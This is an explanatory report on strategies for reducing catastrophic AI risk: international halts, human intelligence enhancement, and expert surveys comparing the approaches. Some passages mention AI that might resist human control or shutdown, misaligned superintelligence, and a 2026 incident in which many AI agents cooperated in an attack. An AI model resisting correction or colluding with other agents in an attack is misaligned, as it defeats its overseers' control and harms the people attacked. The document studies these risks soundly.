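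The danger of secret projects is harder to address. A government that cheated would compete against countries that had stopped, so even a small project could take the lead. It could also start from existing models instead of training one from nothing. Advocates reply that big projects are hard to hide, that any staff member might expose one, and that a government that understood the danger would have little reason to build a system that could kill its own people.

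That last reason is weak for a government that thinks it can control the system. But an imperfect halt can still reduce the risk. Without one, several companies will continue to train AI openly with far more chips than a secret project could hide. A treaty that left only a small, slow secret project running would still delay the danger, as long as the ban on research kept efficiency from improving quickly.

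Some critics fear an international halt more than the risks it is meant to reduce. The draft would let governments track AI researchers, punish them for publishing or teaching forbidden methods, and inspect private data centres. Kratsios has condemned attempts to build "a globalist scheme of control". Only the United States and China would sit on the council at first. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at the UN summit that small states rarely have a say in the rules that affect them.

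Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers. They think the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give a handful of people unrivalled power with little public oversight. They would limit abuse by defining the banned research narrowly and putting several countries in control. But their draft lets the two founding members decide whether to admit others to the council.

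Enforcing a halt could itself cause a catastrophe. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten such attacks even without a treaty, and a treaty could at least set a threshold for them that everyone knows in advance. But a nuclear power that thought the danger exaggerated might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, so members would have to choose between letting the project continue and risking a nuclear war to stop it.

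## Evidence from genetics and neuroscience on making researchers more capable

A halt would leave the alignment problem unsolved, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers would know when they had solved it. They would use the halt to make people more intelligent. They suggest aiming for researchers one or two steps smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann (*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

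Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for enhancing people is mainly about judgement. Alchemists sincerely thought they were close to turning lead into gold, and their mistake did little harm, but researchers who are equally wrong about superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop believing that an idea will work when it won't.

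History gives this hope only modest support. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that never worked. People more capable than either might do better, but there are no known examples. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would succeed, and mainly want more investment in it.

### Human values by default

Carlsmith takes the idea seriously because an enhanced person might already have human-like values, without anyone having to know how to instil them. Building an AI that can safely do alignment research, by contrast, probably requires some success in giving it such values.

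Those values could still shift, because genes that affect intelligence may also affect temperament, and an implant that changes how someone thinks could change what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modest enhancement would leave a person's brain architecture and emotions essentially the same. This is plausible for gains within the existing human range, since very clever people have much the same motives as everyone else, but less certain for the larger gains their plan needs.

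Ordinary human motives also include ambition, and a small group much more capable than everyone else might seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. That could work for adults, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic.

Enhanced researchers might also fail. Anyone who thinks the problem is too hard for AI that matches the best human experts has to explain why somewhat cleverer humans would solve it. One possible answer is that people would have better reason to trust enhanced humans than AI, though they would still have to take the work partly on faith if no one else could understand it.

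Some of these people might choose to build dangerous AI instead. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues that more intelligence would probably still reduce the risk. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce it, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. tsvibt also expects smarter developers to see the danger more clearly, and thinks others would find it hard to ignore warnings from many people who were obviously more capable.

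The first argument does little more than shift the burden of proof, because the effect of making researchers more capable depends on what they choose to work on. AI companies now pay them very well to advance AI capabilities, and many who publicly acknowledge the danger still do this work. An effective halt would largely remove this problem by eliminating those jobs.

### What embryo selection can deliver

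Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already use. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and tests a few cells from each. A company then calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = *E*ₙ × *r* × *s*

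*E*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The within-family correlation, *r*, measures how well differences in score predict differences in IQ between siblings. The last term, *s*, is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, about 10.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. If *r* is 0.3, ten embryos give

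1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6 ≈ 4.9 IQ points

Other assumptions give these results:

| Embryos | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 17.2 |

A better predictor helps much more than extra embryos do. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, and a typical IVF cycle produces five that are fit to test.

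The column for 0.2 is close to the estimate in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019). The polygenic score they used explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.21. They simulated embryos from the genomes of real adults and found an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points from five embryos and 3 from ten.

Predictors have improved since then, but people disagree about how much. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a study of siblings suggesting that common variants can explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families. That would cap the correlation between predicted and actual IQ at about 0.37 and the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 points. The company Herasight claims a gain of 6 points from only five embryos, according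 to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares conflicts of interest. A gain that large would require a correlation of nearly 0.5.

Measurement error may explain part of the gap. Short intelligence tests are noisy, so a genetic score can predict a person's underlying ability better than it predicts one test result. If the tests behind the 14% figure had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for the noise would raise the maximum correlation from 0.37 to 0.37 ÷ √0.6, or 0.48. Even so, 0.48 is the most such a predictor could achieve, and Herasight says its predictor has already reached it.

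Nobody has yet checked these predictions against selected children who have grown up, since a company announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score only in 2021. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In an example by Karavani and colleagues, average parents choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation. Their child has an expected IQ of 106, but a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of being below average. Failed implantations and miscarriages during IVF reduce the gain further. Gwern's *Embryo selection* accounted for them and estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points for two groups of real patients, using the weaker predictors of 2016.

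A small average gain has a larger effect at the extremes. If IQ follows a normal distribution even at very high scores, adding 5 points to everyone would nearly quadruple the share of people above 160. But IVF accounts for only 2–3% of American births. If all those parents used embryo selection, the number of people above 160 in that generation would rise by just 6–9%. The country would have a few more brilliant researchers, but probably none more capable than Einstein.

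### Larger genetic changes

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that even a perfect predictor would add only about 11.5 IQ points when used to select the best of ten embryos. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw more potential in combining selection with eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

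With that technology, a laboratory could turn cells from the best embryo into eggs or sperm, create new embryos, and select again without waiting for a child to grow up. If each round added 5 points, six rounds would add 30. The gains would probably shrink with each round, because selection uses up some of the genetic variation. The predictor would also become less reliable as the embryos became less genetically similar to the people whose data trained it.

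Gene editing could instead change many variants directly, though He Jiankui's 2018 edits to human embryos targeted only one gene. Researchers would first have to know which variants affect intelligence, since many of those in polygenic scores are only located near the ones that do. They would also need extremely accurate tools. If each of 100 edits had an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, an embryo would have only a 37% chance of avoiding it.

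A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* calculates that existing human genetic variants could in theory produce a person with a predicted IQ of around 1700. The calculation assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up far outside the range seen in any living person. IQ scores also rank people against a population, so a score of 1700 has no clear meaning, though there may still be a lot of room for improvement.

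### Adult brains and brain emulation

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But a 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics, which means engineering the genes that children inherit, expects adult methods to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It argues that geneticists can get data from the many people already alive, while someone testing a new brain treatment may wait a year for one data point. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe, but not whether it improves human reasoning. Adult brains have also lost some of the flexibility they had in childhood.

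Brain–computer interfaces show how hard it is to make researchers more capable. Existing implants let paralysed people control a computer by reading signals from a small part of the brain. Neuralink's has about 1,000 electrodes, while the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The *FAQ* suggests that each tenfold increase in electrodes could take several years of research. If each took three years, reaching a million electrodes would take nine. Nobody knows whether that many would make anyone a better researcher, since reading a person's intentions is different from improving their thoughts.

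Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a person's brain in software. Researchers would have to map the brain's connections, learn how its cells behave and simulate them together. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also doesn't show how each cell responds or how connections change as a person learns.

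*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting related work. The field is so small that more money could make a large difference. The report does not address whether an emulation would keep its donor's personality. Keeping it is essential for AI safety, because the main reason to trust an emulation is that it would still have human motives.

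Emulation appeals to Carlsmith because it is the only form of human enhancement he knows of that would not be limited by the speed of biology. Developers could copy a good researcher and run the copies faster than a living brain. He suggests using AI to help develop the technology, and notes that this narrow scientific work could expose AI to fewer dangerous subjects, such as computer security and human psychology, than alignment research would.

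Progress towards emulation could also make AI more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers cannot produce a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which AI developers could use to build more capable systems. A halt would also have to cover this use of partial emulations.

### Why the plan needs a long and reliable halt

The routes differ in where the waiting comes:

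| Route | Time until the method is ready | Time until it produces researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Available now, with small gains | About 20 years or more |
| Stem-cell selection or many edits | Unknown | About 20 years more |
| Implants and other adult methods | Probably decades without a huge programme | Months or years |
| Whole-brain emulation | Longer than the genetic routes, according to the *FAQ* | Potentially very short |

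If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, every route is too slow. The *FAQ* concedes that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AI capable of taking over the world arrived within 15 years. It considers confidence in such short timelines unjustified, partly because current AI mostly copies abilities that people have already demonstrated. This argument is harder to sustain now that Levent Alpöge has used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician had proved unaided.

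The author also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if it probably comes too late. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and that enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that the AI would have arrived in between:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

The benefit is about 1% at 10% a year and less than one in a million at 30%, which is closer to the shorter forecasts. The argument therefore depends on slow AI progress or a successful halt.

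The halt would have to be dependable as well as long. If it has the same chance of collapsing each year, its chances of lasting are:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 1.5% |

Forty years would give selected children 25 years to grow up and train, and 15 to work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and could not win a race against AI companies. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but thinks it unwise to count on a long pause or a rapid route to emulation.

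A long lead time is also a reason to start early. If a halt can't safely end until enhancement is ready, having it ready a year sooner helps as much as extending the halt by a year. Research on enhancement may be easier to arrange than another year of agreement between rival governments.

### Ethical objections

Choosing children for intelligence recalls the eugenics of the early twentieth century. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* points out that this movement led to forced sterilisation and mass murder. Supporters reply that parents would now choose freely. The state would not be coercing them, but they may still feel pressure to keep up with others.

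Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns of false expectations, stigma and treating children as objects, and wants policymakers to consider a ban. He might eventually allow cautious use against serious diseases that appear late in life. The danger of treating children as objects is especially great if adults create them to solve alignment. Those children could not consent, and might prefer other work. tsvibt would make enhancement widely available instead of breeding a chosen team. This respects the children's freedom more but makes it less certain that enough of them would work on alignment.

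Wide availability would also reduce the inequality that enhancement could cause. Astral Codex Ten notes that the price of sequencing a genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2000 to around $100, and that governments could pay for embryo selection. But IVF still costs about $15,000 in the United States and requires minor surgery and weeks of hormones. Polygenic scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, so for now they would benefit less even with equal access.

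Selection may have unwanted effects on health too. Carmi Lab reports that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ are linked to greater risks of anorexia and autism. Astral Codex Ten replies that parents of a naturally gifted child don't regret the gift because of a slightly higher risk of anorexia. This is a good answer for a gain of a few IQ points, where selection picks from embryos the parents could have had anyway. It is much less reassuring about the methods that might produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares want. Those methods involve dozens of edits or repeated rounds of selection, which could produce combinations of genes that no one has ever had.

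## Surveys and forecasts: how researchers rate the strategies

All these strategies have able defenders. Surveys can help show how many researchers agree with them, provided readers distinguish support for a measure from the belief that it would work or that anyone will adopt it.

### Support for slowing down

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future":

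| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry that rivals would carry on. Their answers therefore show how many researchers thought a universal slowdown was desirable, not how many thought it was achievable.

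Respondents agreed more about safety research. About 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority. The definition they were shown included interpretability, formal verification and policy research. After reading a short argument about alignment, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think that working on alignment was more valuable at the time than working on those other problems.

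AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In a survey reported more recently in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests opinion has moved since 2023, though the questions were different. The figure combines people who want a slower pace with people who want a halt, so it does not show majority support for a halt.

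The American public seems to make the same distinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults chose "too fast" in an October poll, and 27% said the pace was about right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

### What experts think the measures would achieve

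For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments continue as they are, and if they instead make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

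| Source of risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | about 17% | 7% |

A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of existential risk. The experts thought that fairly modest efforts would almost halve the danger from misaligned AI over five years. They expected the largest proportional fall, about 60%, in the danger from competition, which suggests they think something can be done about the race between developers.

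The study cannot show which strategy accounts for the lower risk estimates. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined outside audits and another an international agreement. The second column also applies only if somebody adopts the measures.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports the views of 76 experts on 27 specific measures. The experts rated incident reporting, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release especially highly. At least 91% of them considered each measure technically feasible. Technical feasibility is a low bar, since nothing technical prevents a government from requiring audits, for example.

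For technical research, *Expert Survey* (2025) gives the ratings of 53 specialists, who scored research areas out of 5 for importance and for tractability, or how much progress more work would bring. Multiplying the two averages gives a score for "promise":

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank among 105 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 39 |
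| Building AI designs that people can verify | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.1 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.8 | 54 |
| Training AI on feedback from other AI | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.7 | 69 |

The last row comes closest to relying on AI, because an AI replaces humans in judging a model's answers. These specialists found it less promising than formal verification, but only 8 to 12 people rated each of the four areas. If two of the 11 who rated the tractability of formal verification had each scored it one point higher, its promise score would have risen from 11.8 to about 12.5. The ratings also predate the AI-written proofs of 2026, which have made verification look more tractable.

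None of these studies estimates how likely automated alignment research is to succeed. The nearest evidence is in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They invited 182 researchers to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 accepted. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Automated alignment research would use much the same skills, so most of these researchers fear the ability that plan depends on. Some of them may still support the plan because they think the automation is coming anyway and want to direct it towards safety.

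### What they expect governments to do

The clearest evidence that experts judge a strategy's merit separately from its feasibility comes from RAND, a policy research organisation. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a Delphi study with 24 American specialists in AI and policy. A ThinkTankWeekly (2026) summary under the same title gives the number of experts as 16. It reports that they assessed 11 approaches and found nearly all of them desirable, but thought mandatory measures largely infeasible in current American politics. The approaches they found most promising were voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks.

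A measure can be feasible because it requires little of anyone. Companies have kept only some of their voluntary promises, so the experts' favourites may be the measures that are easiest to adopt rather than those that would reduce the risk most. The experts also expected the approaches to be more effective on developers (average score 3.3) than on malicious users (2.3).

The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Critics argued that a precise limit soon stops matching the danger it was meant to capture. Some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. One former company researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all of the researchers favoured transparency, for example through mandatory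 reports on how far a company has automated its research.

Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best AI coding and research systems for internal use. A transparency rule that covered only released models would therefore miss the systems that worried these respondents most.

Few surveys estimate when governments will act on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does so for one modest step, the first time the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU restricts the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median AI expert on its panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026, gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

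Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as blocking a release, because the company had already released them, but it shows that a government can act quickly. Blocking one release is a much smaller step than a binding halt, so if experts think a block by 2030 is about as likely as not, they presumably think a halt by then is much less likely.

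The institute also asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
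| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts said that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they were comparing two possible worlds, not estimating the effect of a policy. Their answers therefore don't show that a policy of slowing progress would cut the risk this century by four-fifths. Progress might be slow because the science is hard, which would also reduce the danger from secret projects, whereas a slowdown by treaty would leave that danger in place.

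### The beliefs that divide researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI, mostly authors of conference papers, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. The average scores show where the groups differ:

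| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

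The groups nearly agree on the value of safety work but disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive and whether people could control it. Field found that these beliefs tend to go together. Respondents who see AI as a controllable tool usually want AGI sooner, while those who see it as an agent that may resist control are more cautious. Most of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". There were only about ten of them, many from a single fellowship programme, so their scores are a weak guide to the field.

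Field suspects that some experts are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation may also be reversed, since people who already take the danger seriously have more reason to read about it.

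The interviews by Field and colleagues show a similar split between AI companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Academics suggested that companies exaggerate to please investors, and company researchers replied that they had watched earlier objections fail. METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration in capabilities to AI, which supports the company researchers' view of the speed of progress but doesn't show that they are right about how to control the results.

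Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of such disputes in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values, then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. The two sides differed mostly over forecasts and causal claims, and seldom over current facts.

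Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the danger is exaggerated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks superintelligence is impossible to control permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, as they have with past technologies, whereas Yampolskiy thinks people could not recover from an existential failure and try again.

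That is close to the dispute over whether safety methods that work on weak systems will transfer to strong ones. Someone who expects failures to be small and recoverable has good reason to trust experiments and resilience, because each failure is a chance to learn. But if they expect the first serious failure to be unrecoverable, they need a method that already works or a halt to AI development.

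People who agree about the danger from AI can still disagree about a treaty because they differ in how much they trust governments. This difference appears in the interviews about red lines and in the forecasts of when a government will restrict an AI release. Some forecasters expect states to use new powers such as those in the EU's AI Act, while others expect voluntary restraint by companies to replace government action.

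### Whether argument changes minds

Field also tested whether reading changes opinions. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts, ranging from a leading AI scientist's explanation of the alignment problem to a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

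Koçak and colleagues note that even months of structured debate between opposing experts produced little convergence. In the best-known attempt, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in 2023. At the end, the worried participants gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but they expected one of the best candidates to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

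Events seem to change some beliefs more than arguments do. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, they gave even odds for 2047. Yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%.

Researchers agree more easily on which questions deserve attention than on strategies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has among its authors Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, whose organisations favour quite different strategies.

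### Six camps compared

The table below shows how each camp rates each strategy. The first rating in each cell is for whether the strategy would work, and the second is for whether people will carry it out. "Partly" means useful alongside other strategies, and "begun" means work has started. A dash means there is no clear statement to base a rating on.

| Strategy | Use AI labour, within limits: Carlsmith | Pace development: Amodei | Halt development: Yudkowsky and Soares | Build AI without goals: Bengio | Strengthen society: Kapoor and colleagues | Danger exaggerated: LeCun |
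|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research | Maybe / – | – / – | No / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| Alignment research led by people | Partly / – | Yes / – | No / – | – / – | Partly / – | Yes / – |
| Safety by proof | Partly / – | – / – | – / – | Yes / begun | – / – | – / – |
| Law and outside auditing | – / – | Partly / begun | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| Resilience | Partly / – | – / – | No / – | – / – | Yes / neglected | Yes / yes |
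| Slowing or halting | Partly / doubtful | Yes / maybe | Yes / – | Supports it / – | – / doubtful | – / – |
| Raising human ability | Maybe / doubtful | – / – | Maybe / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |

Carlsmith represents the first camp in the table because he has discussed most of the alternatives, though Jan Leike is more optimistic about automated research. Yudkowsky and Soares reject automated alignment research in their book because they think an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. LeCun's "yes" for research led by people refers to his faith in gradual engineering, in which developers fix faults as they appear. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which shows that he supported one but not that he believed it would work.

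Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and in that sense they doubt a slowdown. Amodei is a "maybe" because he thinks some of the most useful coordination between companies would need government help.

Researchers disagree most sharply about resilience. LeCun is confident in it and Yudkowsky and Soares reject it because they hold opposite views on whether people could recover from a failure. They agree more about slowing down, which Carlsmith, Amodei, and Yudkowsky and Soares all think would help, although none of them has said with confidence that it will happen. The second rating, how likely a strategy is to be adopted, is missing far more often than the first, because people who promote a strategy usually explain why it would work but seldom estimate that likelihood.

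### How far to trust the numbers

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. He thought many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk.

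Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to such criticism in a methodological *FAQ* for AI Impacts. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5%. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the result. But only 15% of those contacted replied, so the people known to put the risk at 5% or more make up about 8% of everyone contacted.

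Wording also affects the answers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans were unable to control the AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the groups were random and large, so the wording probably caused the difference.

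Survey organisers can misread answers too. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the institute presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when it had asked what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been rapid. It corrected its report after readers objected.

Employment is another source of bias. Eleven of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. Employees of these companies see unreleased systems before anyone else, but many have money and careers at stake, and those who believe most strongly in powerful AI may be the most likely to join. The table of camps has the same problem, since Amodei runs an AI company and Carlsmith joined it in late 2025.

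Most of these surveys also predate the incidents of summer 2026. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that closed on 15 July, just before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Saeri and colleagues finished collecting answers in 2025. Experts who have since read about hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack might rate the danger and the available defences differently.

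Finally, expertise in AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting it. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in November 2026. An error that large about a subject the respondents knew well is a reason to distrust their precise figures for extinction, which they have no experience of.

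Forecasting platforms normally correct such errors by rewarding accurate forecasters, but this does not work for extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus forecasters gave an average 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause, as of March 2026. It adds that this figure is probably too optimistic, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival would not be alive to lose points.
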